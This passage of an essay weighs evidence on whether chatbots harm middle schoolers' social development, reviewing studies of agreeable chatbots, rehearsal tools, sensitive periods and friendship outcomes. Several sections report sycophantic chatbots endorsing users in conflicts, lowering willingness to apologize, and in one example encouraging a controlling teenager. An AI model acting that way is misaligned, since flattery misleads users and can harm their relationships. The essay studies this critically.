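For general advice, the human comparison came from popular Reddit replies and professional columnists. A twelve-year-old would more often ask her best friend, who might well take her side too. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact percentages may not apply to the chatbots children use now.

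In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in one of four disputes. They then read a reply that endorsed or criticized their actions. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an agreeable or a critical chatbot for eight rounds. They then rated how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing.

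| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right, agreeable vs. critical | Willingness to repair, agreeable vs. critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like replies | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, replies labeled human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real past conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The live chat was the most realistic of the three and had the smallest effects. The 10% drop was about half a point on a seven-point scale. In letters to the other person, 50% of participants apologized or admitted fault after agreeable replies, compared with 75% after critical ones. The analysis of the letters was exploratory, though, and nobody checked whether people later repaired a relationship.

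The participants were adults with an average age of 38. Twelve-year-olds could be easier to sway because they have had fewer quarrels to learn from. They might also have more reason to make up, since they will see the child they quarreled with in class the next morning.

The bigger problem is that Cheng and colleagues compared agreeable replies with critical ones. Some or even most of the difference could have come from the critical replies making people more willing to apologize. They didn't include a neutral chatbot because they found that people often took neutral replies as agreement.

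Ibrahim and colleagues did compare agreeable and neutral chatbots, in a study of 1,099 people who each had one conversation about a conflict. Those who talked to the agreeable chatbot didn't blame the other person more, or consider that person's point of view less, than those who talked to the neutral one. This is compatible with the earlier experiments, because someone can understand why a friend is upset and still refuse to apologize. But it suggests that critical replies may explain much of the earlier result. If so, a chatbot that challenged children might help them repair quarrels.

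In the second experiment, replies labeled as human had much the same effect on people's willingness to repair the relationship as identical replies labeled as AI. A friend who always took a girl's side might therefore do as much harm as an agreeable chatbot. But the friend may also know the other girl, or get tired of hearing about the quarrel.

In an account from Stanford University (2026), Myra Cheng said she worried that people would lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations. Her experiments can't show this, because they measured what people intended to do about one conflict after a single exchange, and a person can decide not to apologize without having lost the ability to do so.

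Ibrahim and colleagues tested longer use by randomly assigning 1,364 US adults to no chatbot or to 12 conversations over three weeks with a chatbot in one of the three styles. By the end, people with the agreeable chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). A randomly chosen person from the agreeable group would be less satisfied than one from the neutral group about 56% of the time.

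People who used the agreeable chatbot didn't spend less time with others, and they were no less willing to consider that they might be wrong. The chatbot mainly narrowed the gap between how understood they felt by AI and by other humans. A child who had this experience might begin to find her classmates hard work and make less effort with them, but the trial doesn't show that anyone's skills declined. The researchers also chose topics where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship, so everyday use may have a smaller effect. Cheng and Lee also worked on this research, so it isn't an independent replication of their earlier findings.

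### Chatbots as practice partners

The best argument against the fourth premise is that children can use chatbots to rehearse. A child can try five versions of an apology on a chatbot before apologizing to a classmate. Learners in many fields, including therapy and health care, already practice through role-play, but a skilled human partner is expensive, and a chatbot is available every evening. A chatbot can also explain what went wrong, which an offended classmate may not do.

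For some children, a chatbot might even be a better place to start than a peer because it is unlike one, though this is speculative. If a boy expects hostility, like some of those Dodge studied, a chatbot that stayed calm could give him evidence to the contrary, which his classmates no longer provide.

*Rehearsal (2023)* describes one of the better tests of this idea. All 40 adult participants watched a video on resolving conflicts and received a list of strategies. Half also practiced on simulated opponents. Everyone then argued by text with a researcher who was playing a role and didn't know who had practiced.

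The practice group proposed solutions an average of 2.9 times, compared with 1.5 times in the other group. They addressed the other person's underlying interests twice as often, and averaged one threat or other appeal to power, compared with 2.9 in the other group. The two groups didn't differ significantly on a written quiz about the strategies. Practice seems to have improved people's use of the strategies more than their ability to name them.

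This gain carried over to a real person, but under favorable conditions. The test came right after the training, and the researcher deliberately gave way when participants kept cooperating, which a real classmate may not do. One participant who had practiced but hardly used the strategies explained that, once the other person was rude, "I did not want them to get their way".

Ordinary chatbots may also be poor at playing an opponent in a conflict. When the researchers simply asked a model to do this, it became agreeable too quickly, even if the user had offered no solution. Their first fix overcorrected, and the model rarely changed its position whatever the user tried. The model played a more realistic opponent when they had it classify the user's strategy and estimate how close the conflict was to resolution before replying. An ordinary chatbot doesn't have these steps built in when a child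 asks it to pretend to be her friend.

Koegel and colleagues tested this kind of practice in a younger group, in a trial of 30 autistic people aged 11 to 35. Their program, Noora, presents a statement, such as a complaint about a stressful job, and the user replies. Noora grades the reply for empathy and suggests a better one if necessary. Half of the participants used it for about four weeks, aiming for 10 statements a day, five days a week, while the others waited.

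Before and after this period, each participant had a 20-minute video call with a professional who made comments about good or bad news. Appropriate responses rose from 16.7% to 50.9% in the Noora group and from 28.9% to 31.4% in the waiting group. In nearly all the later calls, the professional didn't know which group the participant was in.

This is encouraging evidence that the skills transfer to conversation with a human, but the trial has some problems. The Noora group started 12 points lower, so it had more room to improve. The 20-point gap in final scores alone would not be statistically significant, because the groups were small and the scores varied a lot. The researchers also had to replace the first 10 people in the Noora group after a technical fault. They matched the replacements to people already in the waiting group, so the original coin flips no longer protected most of the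 comparison from bias.

The skill was also quite narrow. "Oh no!" and "Bummer" both counted as appropriate responses to someone's bad day. These replies can keep a conversation going, but a friend may need to hear more. And the person on the video call was an experienced adult who wanted the conversation to go well, while not every seventh grader will want that.

Dolan (2026), in *Stanford scientists' AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show*, describes a second Noora study, of three autistic interns at a hospital. Job coaches worked comments into ordinary conversations at work, and all three interns responded with more empathy after they began practicing. One intern's share of appropriate responses rose from about 50% to between 75% and 100%. This test is more natural than a scheduled call, but again it did not involve peers. Koegel told Dolan that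 most such programs lack scientific validation and that researchers rarely measure gains outside the program.

The largest of these trials, *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), measured skill only in conversations with AI. In it, 968 adults comforted chatbots that played people with problems such as a lost job or a sick relative. Some received personal feedback from an AI coach after each conversation. Of these, 21.6% improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 9% of those who watched short training videos and 2.9% of those who only practiced.

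The last figure suggests that conversation with a chatbot may teach very little without feedback. The participants also had to listen to the chatbot and comfort it, whereas most companionship users want it to listen to them. A lonely girl may feel better after that kind of conversation, but she hasn't had to notice that someone else was upset.

The children in the Lilo study were closest to middle school age. Elbaum and colleagues had 28 children aged 9 to 11 join the argument about Sagi's party while a chatbot mentor told them when to stop, think or act. Afterward, the children felt more able to cope with unpleasant messages, though not significantly better at recognizing them. They also said they felt safe experimenting because nobody would hold anything they wrote against them.

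The Lilo study had no comparison group, and the children rated themselves before testing their skills in a real situation, so they may have felt more able without being more able. In the *Rehearsal* study, people rated themselves as less cooperative after the live argument, even those who had just cooperated more than the comparison group. The researchers suspected that a real argument had given them a more accurate view of themselves.

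AI can sometimes improve how children treat real people. The systematic review *AI-Driven Interventions for Neurocognitive, Self-Regulation, and Adaptive Skill Development* describes a trial in which children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) read stories with a chatbot and became more cooperative with their parents. Elbaum and colleagues cite a study of Keepon, a robot that intervened in young children's quarrels and prompted more constructive solutions. This approach may be more promising than simulating the other child, because the children still have to deal with each other.

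None of these trials tested whether practicing with a chatbot helps middle schoolers get along with their classmates. But the gains with researchers, professionals and job coaches show that chatbots can teach at least some social skills.

### Three ways Hannah could use a chatbot

Whether a child learns anything also depends on what she uses the chatbot for. Suppose Zoe fails to save Hannah a seat, and Hannah opens a chatbot that evening.

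Hannah could ask the chatbot to play her friend Zoe so she can rehearse what she will say. She types, "Why didn't you save me a seat?" and the chatbot gives a defensive reply. She then tries asking whether the table was full, and that goes better. The next day she asks the real Zoe and learns that an eighth grader took the seat.

If rehearsal works, Hannah should be more likely to have this conversation and handle it better. The first prediction is consistent with Maheshka, Folk and Dunn's experiment on using AI to prepare for difficult conversations. The main danger is that the chatbot, playing Zoe, apologizes at once whatever Hannah types. Hannah would then go to school ready to repeat an accusation that had worked on the chatbot.

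Hannah could instead ask the chatbot for advice, describing what happened and asking whether she is right to be angry. The chatbot would then be helping her interpret what happened, which is a step in Crick and Dodge's model, but it would have only her account. That account leaves out the eighth grader, but the chatbot can still point out that she doesn't know why the seat was taken.

Hannah originally put the chance of an apology at 60%, which made ignoring Zoe worth 4, compared with 2 for asking her what happened. If an agreeable reply raises Hannah's estimate to 80%, ignoring Zoe is worth 7. A more questioning reply could lower the estimate to 30% before she has ignored anyone, and she would ask Zoe instead. The effect of a chatbot's advice should therefore depend heavily on how agreeable the chatbot is.

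Even after bad advice, Hannah can learn from how Zoe reacts. But if no apology comes, she may go back and ask the chatbot why, and she could miss the lesson if it tells her that Zoe is being immature. Ha gave the panel a more serious example of a chatbot encouraging a teenager who wants more control over a partner, which reinforces a pattern that can lead to violence.

Hannah's third option is to talk to the chatbot instead of Zoe. She tells it how much lunch hurt, and it comforts her. In *I am here for you*, the researchers wrote a similar exchange for teenagers to read, about a group that had ignored all of a student's ideas. The warm chatbot replied, "Your ideas matter so much, and I hate that happened to you." It didn't ask why the group might have ignored the ideas or whether the student could raise the problem with the group.

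Hannah would probably feel better that evening, but she would learn nothing new about Zoe, and Zoe wouldn't learn that the seat had mattered. A less agreeable chatbot could correctly tell Hannah that she was being unfair, but she still wouldn't find out how to admit that to Zoe.

The three uses can overlap. Lee asked young people who used AI for their emotions or relationships what they had talked to it about, and they mentioned venting, working out who was right in a conflict and asking whether someone liked them. Some felt better prepared to talk to people afterward, so venting can turn into rehearsal. But Ibrahim and colleagues found that, compared with adults who had talked to a neutral chatbot, those who had one conversation with an agreeable chatbot felt slightly more strongly that they had already talked through their situation enough. They also expected that a friend, partner or relative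 would take more effort to understand them.

The fourth premise is therefore too broad as a claim about chatbots in general, but much stronger for the children Prinstein described. A child who replaces peers with a chatbot is mostly using it in the third way. She could rehearse with the same chatbot, but she would then need a peer with whom to try what she had rehearsed.

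## Whether lost practice has lasting effects

The fifth premise of Prinstein's argument combines two claims. The first is that early adolescence is a sensitive period for social learning, so a year with peers teaches a twelve-year-old more than it would teach a seventeen-year-old. The second is that children don't make up later what they miss at this age. This implies that if a girl has nobody to practice apologizing to at twelve, having several friends at fifteen would come too late to make up for it.

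Even if middle school is a sensitive period for social skills, practice lost then does not necessarily have lasting effects. Suppose social skill runs from 0 to 100 and two girls start sixth grade at 40. One has ordinary contact with peers and closes 30% of her remaining distance to 100 in each of the three years of middle school. The other has half as much contact and closes 15% a year. From ninth grade on, both have ordinary contact, which now closes only 20% a year. Middle school is a sensitive period in this example because the same contact teaches the girls more then than it does later. The second girl is 16 points behind at 14 but only 2 points behind at 24.

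Now suppose there is no sensitive period and ordinary contact closes 20% of the distance at any age. The second girl again has half as much contact in middle school, but her classmates get used to leaving her out, so she still has half as much afterward.

| | Points behind at 14 | Points behind at 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive period, then ordinary contact | 16 | 2 |
| No sensitive period, but half as much contact from then on | 13 | 12 |

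So a child who misses practice during a sensitive period can end up with almost no lasting gap, and a lasting gap can also develop without a sensitive period. These numbers are invented, and the first result holds only if learning slows as a child nears the top of the scale. If ordinary contact added the same number of points every year, a girl who fell behind would stay behind unless she got extra practice.

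The *Rehearsal* and Noora studies showed that adults can learn some social skills. But that doesn't mean most people who missed those skills when they were younger learn them later.

### What changes at puberty

To establish a sensitive period, researchers need to compare the same experience, or the same loss, at different ages. They have done this for the senses and language, according to *Mechanisms of learning and plasticity in childhood and adolescence*. It describes a study by Pant and colleagues in which blindness from birth changed the brain more than blindness that began in adulthood. Brain areas that normally process vision responded to spoken sentences in both groups, but the response was much larger in people born blind, and it varied with the complexity of the grammar only in that group.

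The case is less direct for social learning in adolescence. The neuroscientist Sarah-Jayne Blakemore, who has done much to develop it, argued in *The Developing Social Brain* (2010) that the "social brain", the network of areas people use to understand each other, reorganizes during adolescence. Orben, Tomova and Blakemore (2020) set out more of the evidence in *The effects of social deprivation on adolescent development and mental health*, a review written early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

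From late childhood to the mid-twenties, the brain's grey matter shrinks and its white matter grows. Grey matter is mostly cell bodies and the connections between them, and white matter contains the insulated fibers that carry signals over longer distances. Neuroscientists think these changes partly reflect the brain rewiring itself in response to experience. Over the same years, young people begin to spend more time with peers than with family. They become more sensitive to acceptance and rejection than children or adults, and get better at working out what other people think.

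Puberty probably affects how much children want contact with peers and how they respond to it. *The connecting brain in context* describes hormonal changes that encourage adolescents to seek out other people, and a brain that is primed to learn from those encounters. According to *Towards a youth mental health paradigm*, the brain's reward circuits are particularly sensitive to peers at this age, which may be why teenagers take more risks around others. This sensitivity could make practice more effective, because a child presumably learns more from a reaction she cares about. At twelve, Hannah will think all afternoon about the unsaved seat, which she might have shrugged off at seven.

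But caring more about peers doesn't necessarily mean learning more from them. A boy who is terrified of rejection may stop approaching people and so get less practice. Brain scans don't settle the question either. In *The relationship between puberty and social emotion processing*, Goddings, Burnett Heyes and colleagues (2012) scanned 42 girls aged 11 to 13 while they read about emotions. Reading about social emotions, which require thinking about someone else's mind, activated the social brain more than reading about basic ones. The researchers also measured the girls' hormones and stage of puberty to relate brain activity to both. This is useful for understanding puberty, but it can't show whether losing a friend affects a girl more at twelve than at seventeen.

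Orben and colleagues say that adolescence can be considered a sensitive period for social development. *Towards a youth mental health paradigm* is more cautious, raising only the "possibility" of one for social cognition. *Contextualizing the adolescent social brain* says that the brain and social relationships seem to influence each other, so a difference in a child's brain could be a cause or a result of their friendships.

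The bigger difficulty for Prinstein is that Orben and colleagues define adolescence as ages 10 to 24. Evidence that adolescents differ from adults doesn't show that the middle school years matter more than the later years of adolescence. Robb's "critical window" argument has the same gap.

### Isolated rodents

Researchers can't isolate children from their peers to study the effects, but they have isolated rats and mice. Rodents go through stages of development similar to ours, and after weaning they seek out other young animals to play with. Most of the experiments that Orben and colleagues review took place between about 21 days of age, when pups are weaned, and about 60 days, when they are mature.

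| What researchers did to adolescent animals | What they observed |
|---|---|
| Isolated them for as little as 24 hours | Anxiety, hyperactivity and a stronger response to social rewards |
| Isolated them throughout adolescence | Aggression, overreaction to stress and trouble adapting when a task changed |
| Kept them from peers from about day 21 to day 43, when they play most | Anxiety, depression-like behavior and poorer learning from rewards |
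| Housed them only with an adult | Less pruning of connections at the front of the brain |
| Raised them with animals genetically modified to be less sociable | More aggression |

In these experiments, unlike in most research on children, the researchers decided which subjects to isolate and at what age. Selection therefore can't explain the results, and the researchers could test for a sensitive period by comparing animals isolated at different ages. According to Orben and colleagues, isolation during adolescence disrupts dopamine, a chemical involved in motivation and reward, in ways that isolation before or after adolescence doesn't.

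The evidence on recovery is mixed. Putting rodents back with others after a short isolation relieved some effects, such as anxiety, but those that had begun drinking more alcohol kept doing so. Both halves of the fifth premise therefore have some support in rodents.

The rodent findings don't apply directly to a girl who talks to a chatbot, mainly because the isolation was so extreme. Days 21 to 43 of a rodent's life correspond roughly to human ages 10 to 16, so even the "brief" isolation of 24 hours might be comparable to a child spending nearly four months alone. This conversion is rough, since a night alone may frighten a rat for reasons unrelated to its lifespan. But even a child who talks to a chatbot all evening goes to school the next morning. With 180 school days of six and a half hours, she spends over 1,100 hours a year in a building full of peers.

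Total isolation is also stressful, and Orben and colleagues attribute some of its effects to that stress rather than to missed learning. A child who uses a chatbot because she enjoys it may not be under that kind of stress. She also has parents, and perhaps siblings, while most of the isolated animals had no company at all.

The last two rows of the table are closer to her situation. An adolescent animal that lives only with an adult is a little like a child with loving parents and no friends. One raised among less sociable animals has company, but that company responds poorly. The changes in these animals suggest that the wrong kind of company may not be enough. A chatbot isn't much like an unsociable mouse, though, because if anything it is too eager to respond.

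The evidence has other limits. Most of the experiments used males. The researchers measured outcomes such as aggression, alcohol consumption and learning from rewards, not whether an animal could reconcile after a fight. Orben and colleagues acknowledge that it's unclear how well rodents' social needs correspond to ours.

The strongest human evidence that deprivation can do lasting harm comes from children who grew up in institutions. *The effects of early life adversity on children's mental health* reports that by age 16, half of those with a history of severe institutional deprivation met the criteria for a psychiatric disorder, compared with 15% of children who had never lived in an institution. In Bucharest, children randomly assigned to move to foster care had fewer symptoms than those who stayed in institutions longer. In another study, of Romanian adoptees, children adopted before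 six months of age later had about as many symptoms as children who had never suffered deprivation, while those adopted after that age had more.

Timing clearly mattered for these children, and many didn't fully recover. But they lacked a caregiver in infancy, a far greater loss than having fewer conversations with classmates at twelve.

### Children followed into adulthood

Most of the evidence on ordinary children comes from studies that measured their friendships and followed up with the children years later. *Preadolescent Friendship and Peer Rejection as Predictors of Adult Adjustment* (Bagwell, Newcomb and Bukowski, 1998) compared 30 young adults who had a stable best friend in fifth grade with 30 who had none. Best friends were pairs who had chosen each other. The follow-up came 12 years later, when the participants were in their early twenties.

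Adults who had had a best friend as children had higher self-worth, even after the researchers accounted for how competent they had felt as children. Those whose classmates had rejected them less were doing better in life overall. Friendlessness and rejection were both associated with more psychological symptoms in adulthood, but neither predicted symptoms once the researchers accounted for the other. Many friendless children are also disliked, so the two problems are hard to separate in a study of only 60 people. In a simple comparison of groups this small, only differences of about half a standard deviation or more would be statistically significant, so the study could also have missed real effects.

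Joseph Allen, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, has led the most detailed research of this kind. His group recruited 184 seventh and eighth graders from one public middle school in the southeastern United States and followed them into their thirties. The group also questioned the participants' friends and mothers, so the results depend less on how the participants saw themselves. The group has published many papers on these participants, but agreement among those papers is weaker evidence than agreement between separate studies, because anything unusual about this one school would affect every paper.

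Chango, Allen and colleagues (2015), in *Early Adolescent Peer Foundations of Late Adolescent and Young Adult Psychological Adjustment*, came closest to studying a social skill when they looked at whether 13-year-olds could stay connected to a friend while holding on to their own views. Those who couldn't do this tended to be worse at friendship at 18. This could be because children who haven't learned this skill at 13 don't catch up, or because some people are more difficult than others at every age.

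Narr, Allen and colleagues (2017), in *Close Friendship Strength and Broader Peer Group Desirability as Differential Predictors*, followed 169 of the participants from age 15 to 25. Teens with stronger close friendships at 15 had less anxiety and depression and more self-worth at 25 than their scores at 15 would have predicted. Teens whom many classmates wanted to spend time with ended up more socially anxious. This supports Sullivan's emphasis on one close friend over general popularity. But this follow-up began at 15, after middle school, so a girl who was alone at 12 and had found a close friend by 15 would count among the teens with stronger friendships.

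Allen, Pettit and colleagues (2022), in *A social-development model of the evolution of depressive symptoms*, followed 171 participants to age 30. Those who had been better at forming close friendships in adolescence had fewer depressive symptoms at 27 to 30, even after the researchers accounted for depression, anxiety and behavior problems in adolescence. Friends had rated this ability every year from 13 to 17, and the researchers averaged the ratings. Averaging made the measure more reliable, but it leaves unclear whether the ability mattered more at 13 than at 17.

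*Adolescent close friendships, self-perceived social acceptance, and peer-rated likeability* (2024), another paper from Allen's group, compared those ages directly. It related three measures of peer relationships, at ages 13 to 14 and again at 17 to 18, to seven outcomes at ages 28 to 30. The coefficients in the table are in standard deviations. For example, teens who felt one standard deviation more accepted at 13 to 14 were 0.24 standard deviations more satisfied with their jobs as adults.

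| Measure in adolescence | At 13–14, predicted | At 17–18, predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of closest friendship | Less social anxiety (−0.19) | More job satisfaction (0.21), less romantic insecurity (−0.22) |
| How accepted teens felt | Less social anxiety (−0.19), better health (0.18), more job satisfaction (0.24), less aggression (−0.17) | Less romantic insecurity (−0.24), a greater sense of belonging (0.27) |
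| How many peers wanted their company | Nothing | More social anxiety (0.19) |

In this analysis, early adolescence mattered more than late adolescence for some outcomes, but not consistently. The two outcomes most closely tied to relationships, romantic insecurity and belonging, were linked only to the later years. The associations were also modest. A coefficient of 0.2 is weak enough that a lonely thirteen-year-old could well be contented at thirty.

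The researchers tested 42 possible links and found ten that were statistically significant. About two would be expected by chance, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though one or two of the individual results may well be flukes. The researchers estimated that the study could reliably detect only coefficients above 0.23. Most of the significant coefficients were smaller than that, and small studies that detect weak effects tend to overestimate them.

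How accepted teens felt at 13 to 14 best predicted their later outcomes, while the number of peers who wanted their company predicted none of them. This is a problem for Prinstein's argument, because children with better social skills should be more popular with their classmates. If skills learned at 13 were what had the lasting effect, one would expect popularity to predict at least some of the outcomes. Teens who feel accepted may instead have a generally positive view of their lives, which would also lead them to give more positive answers about their jobs and health at 29.

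None of the three measures predicted adult depression, although a paper by Allen and colleagues two years earlier had linked adolescent friendship to depression in the same group of people. The two papers measured friendship differently and used different controls, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But if a result depends on which friendship questionnaire the researchers used, it is too weak to support a claim about lifelong harm.

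### Whether trouble lasts because it continues

College friendships also predict later well-being. Chopik (2024), in *Friendship Quality in College Predicts Well-Being in Qualitative Life Reflections*, used records on 252 members of the Harvard class of 1964. Those with more and closer friends in their freshman year had more positive relationships (a correlation of 0.23) and less mental illness (−0.25) fifty years later. These correlations are about as large as the coefficients for 13-year-olds, over a much longer period. So friendship in middle school may predict adult life for the same reasons that friendship at any age does.

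*Early adolescent perceived friendship quality aids affective and neural responses*, a smaller study, measured friendship quality at 14 and 17 and resilient functioning at 24. Resilient functioning is roughly how well someone is doing given the adversity they have faced. Friendship quality at 14 explained about 6.5% of the variation in resilient functioning at 24, and friendship quality at 17 explained about 24%.

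The reported statistics imply correlations of about 0.28 between friendship at 14 and functioning at 24, 0.60 between friendship at 14 and at 17, and 0.51 between friendship at 17 and functioning at 24. If friendship at 14 mattered only because it tends to carry over to 17, the first correlation should equal the product of the other two. That product is 0.31, very close to the actual 0.28.

These data show no sign that a bad year at 14 has a lasting effect on people whose friendships are good by 17. That would fit the girl in the earlier example who fell behind because her classmates kept leaving her out. The study had only 50 to 60 people in each analysis, so it could easily have missed a moderate direct effect. A measurement taken at 17 would also naturally predict outcomes at 24 better than one taken at 14. But the result suggests that a school worried about a friendless seventh grader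 should care a great deal about whether she is still friendless in eleventh grade.

### Temperament, family and genes

All of these studies could find a link between early friendships and adult life even if friendships had no effect. An irritable boy may have few friends at 13 and an unhappy marriage at 30 because he is irritable at both ages. If temperament had a correlation of 0.45 with both friendship at 13 and well-being at 30, that alone would produce a correlation of 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.2, between friendship and well-being. This is about as strong as most of the links Allen's group found.

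For *Personality Effects on Romantic Relationship Quality through Friendship Quality* (2014), Yu, Branje and colleagues surveyed two groups of Dutch young people six times, one from age 12 to 21 and the other from 16 to 25. Adolescents with "resilient" personalities, who adapt easily to what a situation requires, had more supportive best friends and fewer conflicts with them than those who were very inhibited or very impulsive. They also later had better romantic relationships, and their better friendships statistically accounted for part of this difference.

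Yu and colleagues' results could mean that easygoing children learn from their friends how to treat a partner, or that being easygoing helps people get along with both friends at 15 and partners at 22. In the second case, replacing some of those friendships with a chatbot would do less harm than the correlation suggests.

Families can have a similar effect. A divorce might separate a girl from her friends, if she has to move, and also make her warier of relationships as an adult. Shy parents may pass on genes that make a child shy and also raise her in a home with few visitors. Researchers could reduce the influence of both family and genes by comparing identical twins who grew up together. If the twin with a close friend at 13 was happier at 30 than the twin without one, neither their genes nor the home they shared could explain the difference. None of the studies above made this comparison.

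Allen's group accounted for income, gender and earlier symptoms, which deals with some of these explanations. But in the 2024 paper they took starting scores at 18, not 13, so they can't rule out that children who were already anxious at 13 felt less accepted because of their anxiety. They also had to use stand-ins for some outcomes. For example, they had no measure of romantic insecurity at 18, so they adjusted for physical attractiveness, which is a poor substitute.

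These adjustments can also hide real effects. If losing friends at 13 makes a girl anxious by 18 and she is still anxious at 30, adjusting for her anxiety at 18 removes much of the harm the researchers are trying to measure. The true effect could therefore be larger or smaller than the published coefficients.

### Kindergarten predicts adult life too

Differences between children that matter for adult life appear well before middle school. In *Early Social-Emotional Functioning and Public Health*, Jones, Greenberg and Crowley (2015) followed 753 children from low-income neighborhoods who were in the Fast Track study but did not receive its program. Kindergarten teachers rated each child on eight items, such as cooperating without prompting and understanding feelings. The researchers compared these ratings with outcomes up to 19 years later, accounting for family background, aggression, early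 reading ability and other differences.

For each extra point on the five-point scale, the odds of finishing high school on time were 1.54 times as high, the odds of having stable employment were 1.66 times as high, and the odds of completing college were twice as high. The odds of an arrest in early adulthood were 40% lower. If 20% of children with a particular rating completed college, doubling the odds would mean that about 33% of those rated one point higher did. The college estimate is imprecise, since the data are compatible with anything from a 7% increase in the odds to an almost fourfold increase.

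The ratings didn't significantly predict alcohol or drug dependence, regular smoking, or emotional and behavioral problems at 25, and Jones and colleagues say their models don't establish cause. Even so, teachers' ratings of six-year-olds predicted a good deal about them at 25.

This makes it unclear how much middle school in particular matters. If children who cooperate well at six also have good friends at 13 and steady jobs at 25, then in a study that starts at 13, the effect of those early skills could look like an effect of friendship. Allen's group can't check for this because it first met its participants in seventh or eighth grade.

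But kindergarten skills could also affect adult outcomes partly through middle school friendships. A girl who shares well at six makes friends more easily, and practicing with those friends may be how she becomes a cooperative adult. Losing them at twelve would then interrupt the process. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to follow children from kindergarten and compare those who started out alike but had different friendships in middle school. In *Preadolescent peer friendships*, Fullerton and Ursano found some data suggesting that the preadolescent years may be particularly important for adult relationships, but they also found few studies of how adults' social support develops or whether there are critical periods for it.

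### School closures as a partial test

The pandemic was the closest thing to an experiment on missed time with peers. Schools closed regardless of any child's personality, so temperament and selection can't explain why children saw less of their friends. *Growing Up in Times of COVID-19* reports on 178 Dutch adolescents with an average age of 14. They had about eight hours of face-to-face contact with friends during weekdays before the lockdown, and far less during it. The paper argues that adolescents learn to keep promises, resolve conflicts and share secrets in close friendships, so the lost contact was a reason for concern.

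But less time together doesn't show that anyone's social skills got worse or stayed worse. No published study appears to have tested the same middle schoolers' social skills before the closures and again several years afterward, as a good test of recovery would require. Teachers' complaints that students came back immature are hard to interpret because the teachers were comparing these students with their memories of earlier classes.

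Even with better data, the closures would be an imperfect guide to what chatbots do, because adolescents could still message, call and play games with peers who had needs and opinions of their own. A child who turns to a chatbot instead doesn't get that contact. Orben and colleagues suggest that online contact with friends may have softened the effects of distancing, and they cite a survey in which 81% of US teens said social media made them feel more connected to their friends.

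Children also lost contact all at once during the school closures and came back together, so everyone was out of practice and nobody had to join a group that had formed without them. A girl who withdraws to a chatbot while her classmates carry on has a harder time rejoining them, so a full recovery from the closures wouldn't prove that she would recover too. Lasting problems would be just as hard to interpret, because many children also had to cope with family illness, a parent's job loss or months of poor teaching.

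Researchers could still learn from comparing children who were in different grades when schools closed. US students who were in sixth grade in March 2020 mostly finished high school in 2026, and those who were in tenth grade finished in 2022. If researchers had tested both groups' social skills at 18, the sixth graders would have had six years to recover and the tenth graders only two. If the sixth graders still did worse, that would be strong evidence that the middle school years are especially important for social skills. Better results might only mean that they had more time to catch up.

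### "Lifelong", "lasting" or "associated with later difficulties"

The evidence supports the most cautious version of the claim, that poor peer relationships in early adolescence are associated with later difficulties, including social anxiety and lower self-worth. These associations are modest and come from small studies, and friendships at other ages have similar ones.

It is a reasonable hypothesis that lost practice has lasting effects on some children, most likely because a child who falls behind gets fewer chances to practice, as in the example of the girl whose classmates kept leaving her out. Allen and colleagues similarly found that relationship difficulties at ages 23 to 26 were part of the path from poor adolescent friendships to depression at the end of the twenties. But nobody has shown that the loss persists in children whose contact with peers returns to normal, and the small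 study of friendship at 14 and 17 gives a little reason to doubt that it does.

"Lifelong" goes beyond the data, because the studies that began in middle school or earlier have followed people no further than their early thirties, and Chopik's fifty-year study began in college. The claim that social learning in early adolescence "matters for life" is easier to defend if it means only that adults use what they learned then, but many listeners will take it to mean that lost practice does permanent damage.

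The earlier illustration assumed that half of the children who saw less of their peers would never make up the practice they missed. No study provides a figure for this. Half seems too high for children who see somewhat less of their friends for a year or two but still have lunch with them every day. Half could be about right for those who reach the end of high school without a close friend, though by then the chatbot may be only one of several reasons.

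## Children with few friends or harmful ones

Prinstein compares chatbots with ordinary friendship, but a boy whom nobody will sit with at lunch can't choose between the two. If he puts the chatbot away, he may spend the evening alone or reading a group chat in which his classmates make fun of him.

Most young people who use chatbots for company have a strong in-person friendship. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 young people worldwide and found that about 93% had at least one such friendship and 33% had an AI companion, according to Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). Even if everyone without a strong friendship had a companion, about 79% of companion users would still have a strong friendship. The argument could therefore fail for friendless children and still hold for most users. But 7% is nearly two children in a class of 25, and having one good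 friend doesn't stop other classmates from bullying a child.

### When peers teach the wrong things

In the 2022 School Crime Supplement, a US government survey, about 19% of students aged 12 to 18 said that other students had bullied them at school that year. About one in four middle schoolers said so. These children have plenty of contact with peers, but some of it may teach them to expect hostility. That expectation made the boys in Dodge's research more likely to retaliate.

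Friends can also harm each other. For *Deviancy Training in Male Adolescent Friendships* (1996), the psychologist Thomas Dishion and colleagues filmed about 200 boys aged 13 and 14, each talking with a friend. In some pairs, the boys laughed when one of them talked about breaking rules. Boys in these pairs became more delinquent over the next two years, even after the researchers accounted for earlier delinquency.

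Boys who were already heading for trouble may have chosen friends who found it funny. But in a randomized trial described in *When Interventions Harm* (Dishion, McCord and Poulin, 1999), high-risk children aged 11 to 14 who met in groups with other high-risk children ended up smoking more and behaving worse at school than those who didn't. A later review by Weiss and colleagues found little sign that group treatment usually has this effect, so the danger probably depends on the group.

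Amanda Rose, a psychologist at the University of Missouri, studied co-rumination, her term for friends going over the same troubles again and again. Rose, Carlson and Waller (2007) followed 813 students in grades 3 to 9 for about six months. Girls and boys who co-ruminated more became closer to their friends, but only the girls also became more depressed and anxious.

These studies partly support the third premise by suggesting that peers have a lot of influence at this age. They also show that more contact with peers isn't always better for a child, but a chatbot isn't necessarily a safer influence. An agreeable one may endorse a bad plan as readily as a delinquent friend would, and it will discuss the same worry at any hour for as long as a child keeps typing.

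Friends can be too agreeable as well. In *It's there when people aren't*, Will Liem, who studies how LGBTQ+ teenagers use AI, told Groos about a girl in her first relationship with another girl. She asked her friends how to be a better partner, and they told her she was doing everything right, but she wanted criticism, so she asked ChatGPT.

### A child whose classmates reject him

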